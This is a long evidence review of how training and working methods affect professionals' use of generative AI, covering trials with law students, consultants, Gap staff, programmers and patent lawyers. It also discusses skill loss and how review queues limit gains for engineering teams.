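Zup Innovation, a Brazilian software company, gave a six-hour course to 238 employees, whom it called AI Advocates. According to *AI Advocate* (2026), the course covered how language models work, how to choose between them and how to use them responsibly. Participants practised with commercial coding tools and with Zup's own. The course also covered the changing role of the engineer, colleagues who resist AI and ways to measure AI's effect other than development time. With so much to cover in six hours, participants can't have practised much with any one tool. Training 238 people shows that Zup could run the course at some scale, but not that anyone's work improved afterwards.

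OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT licences to the bank BBVA, reports that BBVA started by giving staff an approved, secure tool with clear limits. The bank also trained 250 senior leaders, including the chief executive and the chairman. Employees went on to build thousands of customised assistants. One of them, in Peru, has more than 3,000 users and cut the time to handle a query from about 7.5 minutes to about one. This measured saving comes from a single assistant that does one narrow job well, so it is little evidence of the training's effect and can't be generalised to the other assistants.

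The drug company BMS offers the clearest case of support leading to finished work. According to Armstrong and Shah, a team's early attempts to speed up applications for drug approval with generative AI failed, and the company was ready to drop the project. BMS then set up an accelerator programme, in which teams gradually improved their AI tools over two-week periods until they were ready for real use. Like much engineering paperwork, drug applications are long, technical and subject to a regulator's approval. But this is a single success story, and the team was improving its AI tool as well as its own skills.

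Training providers also like to report certificates. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026), in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, used AI to produce a knowledge base of about 3,000 pages. Three learners studied only from it and passed an NVIDIA certification exam on AI agents, while fourteen others were still preparing. Nguyen and colleagues do not generalise from three people. Even a large number of passes would show only that people had learned how AI agents work, not that they could direct or check one.

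### Ten minutes of training for law students

Randomized trials give firmer evidence than headcounts and certificates. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an issue-spotting exam, which asks students to identify the legal problems in a written scenario. They randomly assigned each student to work without AI, with the option of using a language model, or with that option plus about ten minutes of training.

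Among students with access to the model, 41% of those who received training used it, compared with 26% of those who did not. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained students with access, or about a third of a letter grade (p = 0.027). Students who had access without training did no better than those with no AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

Training could have raised the scores by persuading more students to use the model or by helping those who would have used it anyway. To separate these effects, Chen and Bao used principal stratification, which here groups students by whether they would use the model with or without training, only if trained, or never. Each student experiences only one condition, so nobody can observe which group a student belongs to, and the method relies on assumptions to estimate the average effect for each group. The estimates suggest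 that training raised scores mostly by persuading more students to use the model, but the confidence intervals are wide.

If the 0.27-point gain came entirely from the extra 15% of students who used the model, each of them would have gained about 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. That seems too much for ten minutes of training and one exam. Either the training also helped some students who would have used the model anyway, or the true effect is smaller than 0.27. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 55 students, so the rise from 26% to 41% amounts to about eight people.

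Still, this is the best evidence that a very short course can be worth giving. The training took only ten minutes, and students who had access without training did not benefit.

### Consultants who learned to prompt and got more answers wrong

An earlier trial shows that instruction in prompting can do harm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group had no AI, another had GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and a third had the same model and an overview of prompting, with videos and documents on how to use it effectively. About one in six participants had an engineering degree, though all worked as consultants.

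Half the consultants did up to 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as listing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. The other half used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

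| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand advice: correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand advice: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand advice: rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, the overview improved quality a little, but nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from access to GPT-4. On the brand advice, the consultants who had seen the overview were the fastest, wrote the most coherent answers and were wrong most often. A manager who didn't know the right answer would probably have thought this group's reports were the best of the three.

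Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation. The times in the table fit this. The overview may have made people more willing to hand over the whole problem, and better prompts would also have produced more persuasive text around the wrong answer. However, the gap between the two groups with GPT-4 could be partly luck. By a rough calculation, a gap that large between groups of about 120 people would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The drop from the group without AI to either group with it is much less likely to be due to chance.

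Current models would probably find the details in those interviews, so the 60% should not be read as a forecast for today. The same thing can still happen on tasks beyond a model's ability. An engineering example might be a set of drawings that looks complete, with a site engineer's note filed elsewhere that the client now wants a wall removed.

### A compulsory method at Gap

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two approaches to training with 388 employees of the retailer Gap during a one-day event. The employees worked in 194 pairs, and about a fifth of them had digital, data or technology jobs. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, and the researchers, who work for Microsoft, varied only how people used it.

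In the first exercise, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Every item had to include a specific detail, such as a named system or a number. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to follow a protocol called Create-Out-Loud, in which they talked the plan through on a video call and then asked Copilot to write the first draft from the transcript.

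The pairs who followed the protocol did much worse. They averaged 10.68 out of 22, compared with 15.63 for the others, and 26 of the 97 pairs produced no document, compared with four.

The time of day and the grading method may have affected these numbers. All the pairs without the protocol worked in the morning, and all those with it worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would need an effect about three times as large as the largest known time-of-day effects to explain the gap, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. The grader, an AI model called GPT-4o-mini, gave higher scores to longer documents, and the morning pairs wrote 740 words on average while the afternoon pairs wrote 454. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from about 5 points to 3.3, which is still large.

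Many afternoon pairs also did not manage to follow the protocol. Of the 62 that gave enough information to tell, 23 could not get onto a call together. But the 22 pairs who did everything as intended averaged 12.5, compared with 17.2 for the morning pairs in the same comparison, so failed calls do not fully explain the gap. The protocol took up time that the other pairs spent writing, and Copilot could use only what the two people said aloud. Colleagues who both already know a system's name or an exact number can easily leave it out of their conversation.

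The second exercise tested training meant to change how people thought about AI. Each person wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, covering privacy, jobs and energy use. The morning group first had ordinary training on Copilot's features and basic prompts. The afternoon group had training that presented AI as a "thought partner" or a smart intern, and practised going back and forth with it.

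The average scores were 18.1 out of 20 for the afternoon group and 17.3 for the morning group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The exercise was too easy for the grader to separate good work from very good work, since 68% of documents got full marks. Human graders who checked a sample gave much lower scores. After seeing how many documents had full marks, Farach and colleagues chose to compare the share of perfect scores, which was 77.0% in the afternoon group and 61.8% in the morning group.

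Those percentages also leave out everyone who handed in nothing, which was 55% of the afternoon group and 37% of the morning group. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 67 of 194 people (35%) in the afternoon group wrote a perfect document, compared with 76 of 194 (39%) in the morning group, so the apparent advantage disappears. This count is somewhat unfair to the mindset training, because some people went home early after a long day and a frustrating first exercise. But if the less committed people left, those who stayed would have scored well whatever training they had. The trial gives only weak support for the idea that thinking of AI as a partner produces better work.

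Between the two exercises, the afternoon group also became keener on exploring AI. Farach and colleagues think most of the increase came from people recovering from the first exercise, which had lowered their opinion of AI.

### Trials without results yet

Four newer trials are large enough to settle some of these questions. Their designs are in a public registry, but no results appear to be out yet.

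*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026) describes a planned trial with about 10,000 employees of one of the largest banks in Europe. The bank is probably BBVA, since three of the researchers work there. Three others work for OpenAI. The researchers planned to divide the employees at random into four equal groups. One would get short, specialised training sessions, one emails that encourage use and share examples, one both, and one neither. This design can show whether training adds anything to emails, which cost far less. The training and emails were to run for four weeks from 18 May 2026, and the researchers planned to check whether any change lasted into weeks five to eight. They are particularly interested in "laggards", employees who have access to AI but have not made it part of their work.

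The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. This is a good measure of use but a poor measure of skill, because someone who learns to give all the context in one clear request might send fewer messages after good training. The researchers will also look at the range of tools people use and ask them how much time they save, but the registered plan does not include a measure of work quality.

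Castro et al. (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, are testing peer helpers at a commercial bank whose staff use a generative tool to assess loan applications. They randomly chose one branch in each of 20 matched pairs to have a designated helper, who encourages colleagues, sorts out problems and passes on what people learn. All 40 branches get the tool and the standard training, so the comparison should show the helper's effect. The trial runs from September 2026 to December 2027 and may later include another 40 branches.

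This design can separate the influence of colleagues from similarity between them, which the Microsoft figures could not. Castro et al. also measure the quality of the loan officers' decisions, which is closer to what an employer cares about. But with only 20 branches in each group, a moderate effect could be hard to detect. The bank also picks helpers who are both helpful and good with technology, and a firm that appoints whoever is free may do worse.

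The trial closest to everyday engineering is at Siemens. Berndt et al. (2026), in *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, registered a trial with about 1,500 engineering teams and between 2,000 and 4,500 engineers, who use an AI tool to write code, design interfaces and configure hardware. A third of the teams get no incentive to experiment with the tool, a third get individual incentives, and a third get incentives for the team and its manager. The incentives were due to run from February to April 2026. The researchers track compile errors, the time between compilations, and use of the tool, including whether engineers still use it in weeks 9 to 12.

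The trial tests motivation rather than training. The researchers suspect that engineers hold back because they put in the effort to learn while the company gets most of the benefit. If the incentives work, many engineers can presumably teach themselves once they have a reason to. If they don't, a lack of skill or a poorly suited tool would be a more likely explanation for why engineers hold back.

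In a one-day experiment in August 2026, Bennett et al. (*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company to work without AI or with a weaker or stronger set of models. Staff without coding skills always had some AI, because the researchers thought it unfair to ask them to program without it. Nobody received training, but everyone first took tests and surveys that measured their coding knowledge, experience and expertise with AI.

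The results should show whether people who know more about AI gain more from it, which would help a firm decide what to teach. Even a clear pattern would not prove that a course can produce the same gain, because people who already know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as curiosity. Participants also receive some requirements as a formal specification and others as a transcript of an interview with someone who isn't technical. If AI helps much less with the interviews, as the researchers expect, that would strengthen the case for training engineers to turn a client's wishes into a specification.

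### What carries over to engineers

No randomized trial of AI training for working engineers appears to have been published.

One trial, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), did use engineering material, though with students. Researchers randomly assigned 95 undergraduates with no background in construction to study construction engineering with an AI assistant and a structured framework for prompting, with the assistant but no framework, or with only lecture slides. On a later test without AI, students who had the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had slides, which puts the average student in the framework group above about 80% of the slides group. Students who used the assistant without the framework scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides group, which is close to no difference.

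Similarly, Anand and Idan found a hint that a concept map helped novices who studied with ChatGPT. Such structure should help new graduates, or a mechanical engineer who moves into construction. An engineer with twenty years in the field already knows which questions matter and would probably gain much less. Like Anand and Idan's exam, the test measured learning, not work done with the tool.

Chen and Bao found that brief training gets hesitant people to start using generative AI. This should apply fairly well to engineers, because doubts about reliability, which Chen and Bao give as a reason for low use, hold engineers back too. But training that works by adding users helps less as the number of non-users shrinks. Most architecture and engineering workers in the US already used generative AI for work by early 2026, compared with about a quarter of the untrained law students. A ten-minute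 introduction would probably do little for engineers who use the tools every week.

The grades don't carry over to engineering, because an issue-spotting exam usually gives marks for each real problem identified, with little penalty for a doubtful extra one, while a single invented load can spoil a structural model. A gain in marks could come from the AI model suggesting more points to cover, which is of limited use to an engineer who needs every value to be right.

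The consultants' overconfidence is more likely to carry over to engineers, and it may be worse in physical engineering, where more of the decisive facts are missing from the files. Engineers have stronger checks than the consultants had, since they can run a simulation or compare a total load with a hand calculation. But those checks help only if engineers still do them when the tool's answer looks neat and complete.

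The Gap result is a warning against making people follow an untried procedure, not against procedures in general. Engineers already follow many, such as independent checks of calculations. Create-Out-Loud dictated how people produced the first draft, whereas a rule that someone must check the loads against the brief before a model leaves the office lets the engineer produce the model in any way that works. A firm could try a new procedure with a few teams first and count how many complete it.

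All three trials of working methods or training also measured people within hours, on tasks that took minutes. Farach and colleagues point to earlier research in which changes in attitude after brief training faded unless something reinforced them. Researchers can check for this. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomized trial in an introductory programming course, found that brief instruction improved how students prompted when they wanted to learn. The researchers tested the students again about six weeks later, on paper and without AI. A company could similarly give engineers a second exercise two months after a course, when they are back to their usual deadlines.

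The exercise could borrow from the consultants' trial. Trainees would get a design brief in which the deciding fact sits in a site note or an email, use the tool to produce a design, and sign it off. The trainer would then show them what they had missed. This would give engineers practice in deciding when to trust a fluent answer, which the consultants evidently did not learn from the prompting overview. The briefs would need replacing from time to time, because a later model may pick up a detail that an earlier one overlooks.

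## Whether engineers keep their own expertise while using the tools

Practising on briefs with a hidden fact helps only engineers who know their field well enough to sense that something is missing. Most of them learned this by doing the work. A structural engineer who has entered loads by hand for ten years has probably left out the snow load at least once, noticed that the total was too low and gone back to find out why. An engineer who asks a generative tool for the model skips that search. Delegation removes some of the practice that builds the expertise engineers need to check the output, so those who delegate for years could become worse at checking tools that they rely on more and more.

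In Vella and Blincoe's survey, 82% of software engineers said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, which is some evidence that they are getting less practice. *Agents That Teach* (2026) uses the term "knowledge debt" for what builds up when an agent changes code in ways the developer doesn't fully understand. But checking an agent's work is a different kind of practice, and it might teach an engineer a lot.

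Researchers have mostly studied skill formation (learning something new) rather than skill loss (getting worse at something already learned), because an hour-long session is long enough to see whether people learned something but far too short for an experienced engineer to lose a skill.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that run several tasks at once. Such a program has to start a task, carry on with others while it waits, and handle any that fail. Programmers often learn how to do this at work.

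The participants had up to 35 minutes to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones, and a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. The researchers left out questions on writing code, because an AI tool or a web search easily fixes mistakes in syntax.

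The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which ran the fellowship that supported the work. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). AI may have saved somewhat more time, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it finished.

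The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Programmers can learn a lot from some of these errors. For example, Python gives a warning when a programmer creates a job but forgets to tell the program to wait for it, and a programmer who works out what the warning means learns one of the ideas on the quiz.

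Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
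| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Participants who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as those without AI. Those who had it fix their errors were the slowest and scored lowest. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so people who already understood this kind of programming may have both asked better questions and scored higher. Effort seems to matter less than attention, since participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

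### A business problem with and without AI

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result from a much larger trial. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. They had to read a report containing a chart and a table, diagnose the problem and propose a solution. The researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. Straight afterwards, everyone answered questions without the assistant. The main question asked them to explain the cause of the problem to the boss, who hadn't yet read their reply.

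The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other course after high school with people who had less education. All scores are in standard deviations from the average of the less educated people who worked without AI.

| | Less education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the task from having AI | 1.242 | 0.834 |
| Gain on the follow-up, after AI was gone | 0.171 | 0.071 (could be chance) |

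Without AI, the more educated group outperformed the less educated group on the task by 0.548. With AI, the gap was only 0.139. In the follow-up, when people no longer had AI, the gap among those who had used it was 0.200, which is wider than with AI but less than half the gap without it. Neither group did worse on average for having used AI.

That seems to conflict with Shen and Tamkin's finding because the two tests measured different things. In the cafeteria test, someone could explain the problem to the boss by repeating what the assistant had said a few minutes earlier. The Trio quiz required people to apply ideas to code they had not seen. An engineer could likewise use a tool to find out why a pump vibrates and explain the cause well to the client, yet be no better at diagnosing the next pump. Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" for this reason, and say their follow-up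 does not measure durable skill.

Among people who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who spent more than the median time and those who spent less submitted equally good answers. On the follow-up, the slower group scored 0.732 above a comparison group that had spent little time and asked for little help, while the faster group scored only 0.065 above it. Cruces and colleagues did not assign people to work slowly, so conscientiousness may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the Trio trial.

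### One session, a junior sample and an old model

The gap in learning appears to last beyond an hour-long session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI did better on a coding assessment (0.89 against 0.69) but remembered less of it, and the difference was just as large two days later (0.39 against 0.52). Two days is too short to show whether the gap would last over a career.

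When programmers learned a new library in Shen and Tamkin's trial, those without AI scored higher than those with it at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or longer, which weakens the objection that the trial tested only juniors. The trial cannot show whether experienced programmers who use AI would also lose skills they already had.

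In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke also objects that half the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code, and that excluding the people who mostly retyped, the AI users were 25% faster. Dropping slow people from only one group would make almost any tool look fast, though the figure fairly describes what people can do with AI. Goedecke also points out that GPT-4o was old by the time of the study. A better model would probably have saved more time, but it would also have left people fewer errors to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because agents need even less from the user.

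Goedecke's best point is that engineers can make up for learning less per task by finishing more tasks. If an engineer learns 75% as much per task with AI, they need to finish a third more tasks to learn as much in total. Goedecke made up the 75% figure, but it happens to match the ratio of the two quiz averages. At Microsoft, engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests, which would leave them learning about 7% less overall. This estimate is generous because it assumes engineers learn as much from every extra task, when they learn very little from the tenth routine fix. But faster work could well make up for most of the loss, and an engineer who sees more parts of a system gains some breadth.

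It is also possible that the lost skills won't matter. Goedecke notes that firms pay software engineers to deliver working code, and that learning is a by-product. Engineers can do without remembering SAP2000's exact table names. The ability to find errors is more likely to matter, because people need it to check an agent's work, and the Trio participants lost most there. It may matter less as agents get better at testing their own work, though this will probably happen later in physical engineering than in software.

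### What happens to experienced people over months

No published study appears to have followed working engineers for months and then tested them without their tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI and human judgement, finds only usage logs and self-reports for software engineering. The gap exists partly because usage logs record how huge numbers of people apply skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026).

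The closest evidence comes from a trial with lawyers. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms an AI drafting tool for three months. Patent drafting is fairly close to engineering paperwork because both are technical and precise, and a missing detail can be expensive. Attorneys who did not know who had used AI scored the drafts of lawyers with the tool 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

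At the end, all the lawyers reviewed a patent draft without AI. Those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, and the senior ones 0.45 higher, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Junior lawyers, with under seven years' experience, showed no average gain but had more good results and more poor ones. Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in an interview reported in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

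This study is the best evidence that experienced professionals can use AI for months without losing skill, and can even improve. But only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed it. According to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), just 24 juniors took the test without AI, seven of them from the group that never had the tool, so the finding about juniors is uncertain. Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers work there. The test also suited the lawyers who had used AI, because people with a drafting tool spend more of their time reviewing drafts. Senior lawyers may have become better at reviewing but slightly worse at writing.

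That would be a good trade for an engineer who mostly checks other people's work, but a worse one for an engineer who may need to design something unusual from scratch.

Evidence from medicine is less reassuring but also weaker. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the rate at which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics quoted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* point out that the study included only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the rate, and that the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. By contrast, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites earlier research on customer support workers who had been using an AI assistant. When the assistant went down, they still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

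For software engineers, the only evidence comes from surveys of their opinions, which did not test their skills. In a survey from mid-2026, programmers with more than about five years' experience rated 22 of 26 aspects of their work lower with AI than without it, while less experienced programmers did so for 14 (*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, 2026). Less experienced programmers rated finding and fixing bugs higher with AI. Of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond them, and some said they had learned new skills by using AI. These findings are compatible, since the same person could enjoy familiar work less with AI and try more unfamiliar work.

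### Which uses teach and which only produce

A retraining course should teach engineers to choose how they use the tool based on whether they need to learn from the task. Letting an agent do the whole job is fine if the engineer already knows the work well or will never need to check it. If engineers will have to judge similar results later, it is better for them to use the tool in a way that still requires them to think through the problem.

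Asking for explanations or hints instead of answers is the easiest change to make. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems with or without an assistant, then took the assistant away. In the better-controlled of two experiments, people who had had access to the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Among those with access, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. This comparison is less reliable than the overall one because people who had access but didn't use the assistant did best, at 89%, which suggests that more able or more motivated people needed it less.

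Yao describes a stronger test, in which researchers changed the tool. High-school students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% better marks in maths practice but 17% worse marks in an exam without it. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without harming exam results. A firm could set up its assistant to give hints to people who are learning, and some coding tools already have a learning mode.

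In the Trio trial, people who had the AI write code and then asked for explanations took 24 minutes, roughly a quarter longer than the 19.5 minutes for those who delegated everything. Engineers under deadline pressure will skip the explanations unless their manager has agreed to the extra time.

People can also learn from a good example without much effort. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI improved more than those who practised alone, while working less hard. They did no better than people who only saw an AI-written letter that they couldn't edit, so they probably learned from the example. This may work best where readers can see quality in the text, as with a clear cover letter. It may work less well for a controller program, where a wrong alarm setting looks just like a right one.

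Engineers could write down what they expect controller code to do before they see the tool's answer. An automation engineer might note what each sensor signal means and what should happen if the gripper closes slowly, then compare the notes with the agent's program. This makes the engineer recall the knowledge needed to check the program, and any disagreement shows either a fault in the program or a gap in the engineer's understanding. Nobody seems to have tested this with engineers. It is a guess based on the Trio trial, where people who dealt with their own errors learned more from them.

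Engineers moving into a new area should probably do the first few jobs largely by hand, since the juniors in the patent trial gained less reliably than the seniors. This applies to a senior mechanical engineer learning controller programming as well as to a graduate. Experienced engineers working in their own field can probably learn from criticising the tool's drafts.

Firms also need to check people's skills without the tool from time to time, because they can no longer judge those skills from finished work. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, among programmers who did not reach two elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. Programmers who did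 reach the contests showed no clear slowdown. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who have AI solve their practice problems for them, but not those who use it to help them practise. Yao had to infer who used AI, and these programmers are far from typical engineers.

An engineering firm could check its engineers' skills twice a year by having each one review a colleague's old design containing a planted fault, using only a calculator and the brief. If an engineer misses faults they would once have caught, the firm can give them more of that work to do by hand.

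## How uneven skills affect teams and the workflows they share

Engineers who can still spot a planted fault are usually the ones who check their colleagues' designs. When only some of those colleagues learn to use generative tools well, the checkers notice early because they receive more drafts, which vary more. How much of an engineer's gain from the tools reaches a client depends a lot on these handovers.

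### Why faster drafting speeds up the whole job only a little

In the 1960s, the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a computer gains when only part of a calculation gets faster. His formula also works for an engineering job:

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Here $S$ is how many times faster the whole job becomes, $p$ is the share of the original time that the tool affects, and $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes.

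Suppose a drainage design takes 100 hours, including 30 hours of drafting, and a tool makes the drafting twice as fast. Then $p$ is 0.3, $s$ is 2 and $S$ is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The design now takes 85 hours, so the team works about 18% faster. Even if the tool drafted instantly, the other 70 hours of work would remain, and the team would work only about 43% faster.

Checking can use up some of the time saved. If the job includes 20 hours of checking and generated drafts take a quarter longer to check, the time saved drops from 15 hours to 10 and the gain falls to 11%.

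Amdahl's formula includes only working hours. Most designs also spend time waiting for review, and this waiting time can grow much faster than the amount of work.

### A reviewer with little spare time

Take a reviewer who can check 12 items a week, or one every 3 hours and 20 minutes. If items arrive at irregular times and some take longer to check than others, a standard formula gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review:

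$$T=\frac{1}{\text{capacity}-\text{arrivals}}$$

With 10 items arriving each week, the delay $T$ is 1/(12 − 10), or half a week. With 11.5 items, it is 1/(12 − 11.5), or two weeks, so a 15% increase in work quadruples the delay.

| Items arriving each week | Spare capacity | Average time per item | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | under one working day | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | half a week | 5 |
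| 11 | 1 | one week | 11 |
| 11.5 | 0.5 | two weeks | 23 |
| 12.4 | none | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Spare capacity matters because work comes in clusters. A reviewer with two free slots a week clears a busy Monday's work by about Thursday, but a reviewer with half a slot is still working through it when the next cluster arrives. The last row of the table is 24% above 10, the rise in merged pull requests that Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated for agent users at Microsoft.

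The formula describes what happens if reviewers keep to the same standard and the same hours. In practice, they work late, ask someone else to help or read less carefully.

### How uneven skill makes the queue worse

Suppose the 10 items come from five engineers who each submit two a week. Two of them become skilled with an agent and now submit 2.75 each, which brings the total to 11.5. All five then wait two weeks for a review. The team finishes 15% more items, so a manager who counts items sees a success. But the other three engineers, who work as they did before, get their work back after four times as long and might reasonably conclude that AI has made things worse.

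Low skill can cause the same delay even if no extra items arrive. If some engineers submit generated drafts they have barely checked, the average review might take half an hour longer. The reviewer's capacity would fall to about 10.5 items a week, and with 10 still arriving, the wait would again be two weeks.

Drafts also come in different formats, and the reviewer has to check each one differently. One engineer might submit a frame model built by hand, another a generated script, and a third a calculation copied from a chat window. The reviewer checks a hand-built model in the places where people usually make mistakes, but has to check that a generated script includes every load in the brief.

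Skilled users also become informal support staff. If eight colleagues each ask for half an hour of help a week and two skilled users share the work, each loses two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week. That time is well spent if the colleagues improve instead of asking the same questions every week. Nobody seems to have measured this load among engineers, and it rarely appears on a timesheet.

The two fast engineers could remove the extra delay by doing some of the reviewing. Checking their additional 1.5 items takes about five hours a week, or two and a half hours per engineer. This works only if they know the field well enough to review other people's designs, which being quick with an agent does not guarantee.

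### Habits that people can change alone

The largest trial of an office assistant suggests that people adopt new habits more easily when nobody else has to agree. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside email, documents and video meetings. The researchers could see from Microsoft's logs how people spent their time, but not the content of their work.

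Workers who got a Copilot licence, including those who didn't use it, spent on average 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in at least half the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. They answered about as many email conversations as before, so they did roughly the same work in less time.

Time spent in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues consider whether workers filled the time they saved with more discussion, or could not shorten a meeting without their colleagues' agreement. The researchers prefer the second explanation because time in recurring meetings also stayed the same. It also fits the finding that people with Copilot were slightly more likely to join late or leave early, which anyone can do without their colleagues' agreement.

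A simpler explanation is also possible. A tool that summarises a meeting afterwards may just not make the meeting shorter.

Documents that several people worked on are a partial exception, because regular users finished them about three days (25%) sooner. Documents they wrote alone took as long as before. So the tool can speed up shared work, perhaps by helping people keep up with each other's edits. This happened without anyone having to reorganise who wrote what.

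Workers with a Copilot licence used it in 6% of weeks on average at the lowest-use firm and in 75% at the highest-use firm. Which firm people worked for alone accounted for 25.6% of the variation in their use. Their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents accounted for 11.8%, and their industry for less than 5%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain the differences between firms, but had no data on either.

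The trial gives some evidence that firms can influence use of the tool, but it does not show how. Some firms may have had more work that suited the tool.

Having colleagues with licences made little difference to predicted use, which rose by less than one percentage point as the share of close colleagues with licences went from zero to the median of 12%. This slightly strengthens the doubt about how much the Microsoft engineers influenced each other, though a colleague's licence is a weaker signal than actual use.

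Dillon and colleagues also found no significant differences in how Copilot changed the work of people with more licensed colleagues and people with fewer. Even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. A team probably can't reorganise its work around a tool that only about a third of its members have, so the trial cannot show what happens when everyone has it. Copilot was also new and much weaker than current assistants, and the researchers who led the trial work for the company that sells it.

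### Individuals, pairs and the line between professions

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that comes closer to engineering, because it included research and development (R&D) staff. The trial ran from May to July 2024, and the analysis covered 791 professionals (776 in the earlier working paper). In a one-day online workshop, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as a new product or packaging.

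The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one R&D and one commercial professional. Everyone with AI got an hour of training and a list of recommended prompts, so the results show the effect of the tool and the training together. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones involved AI.

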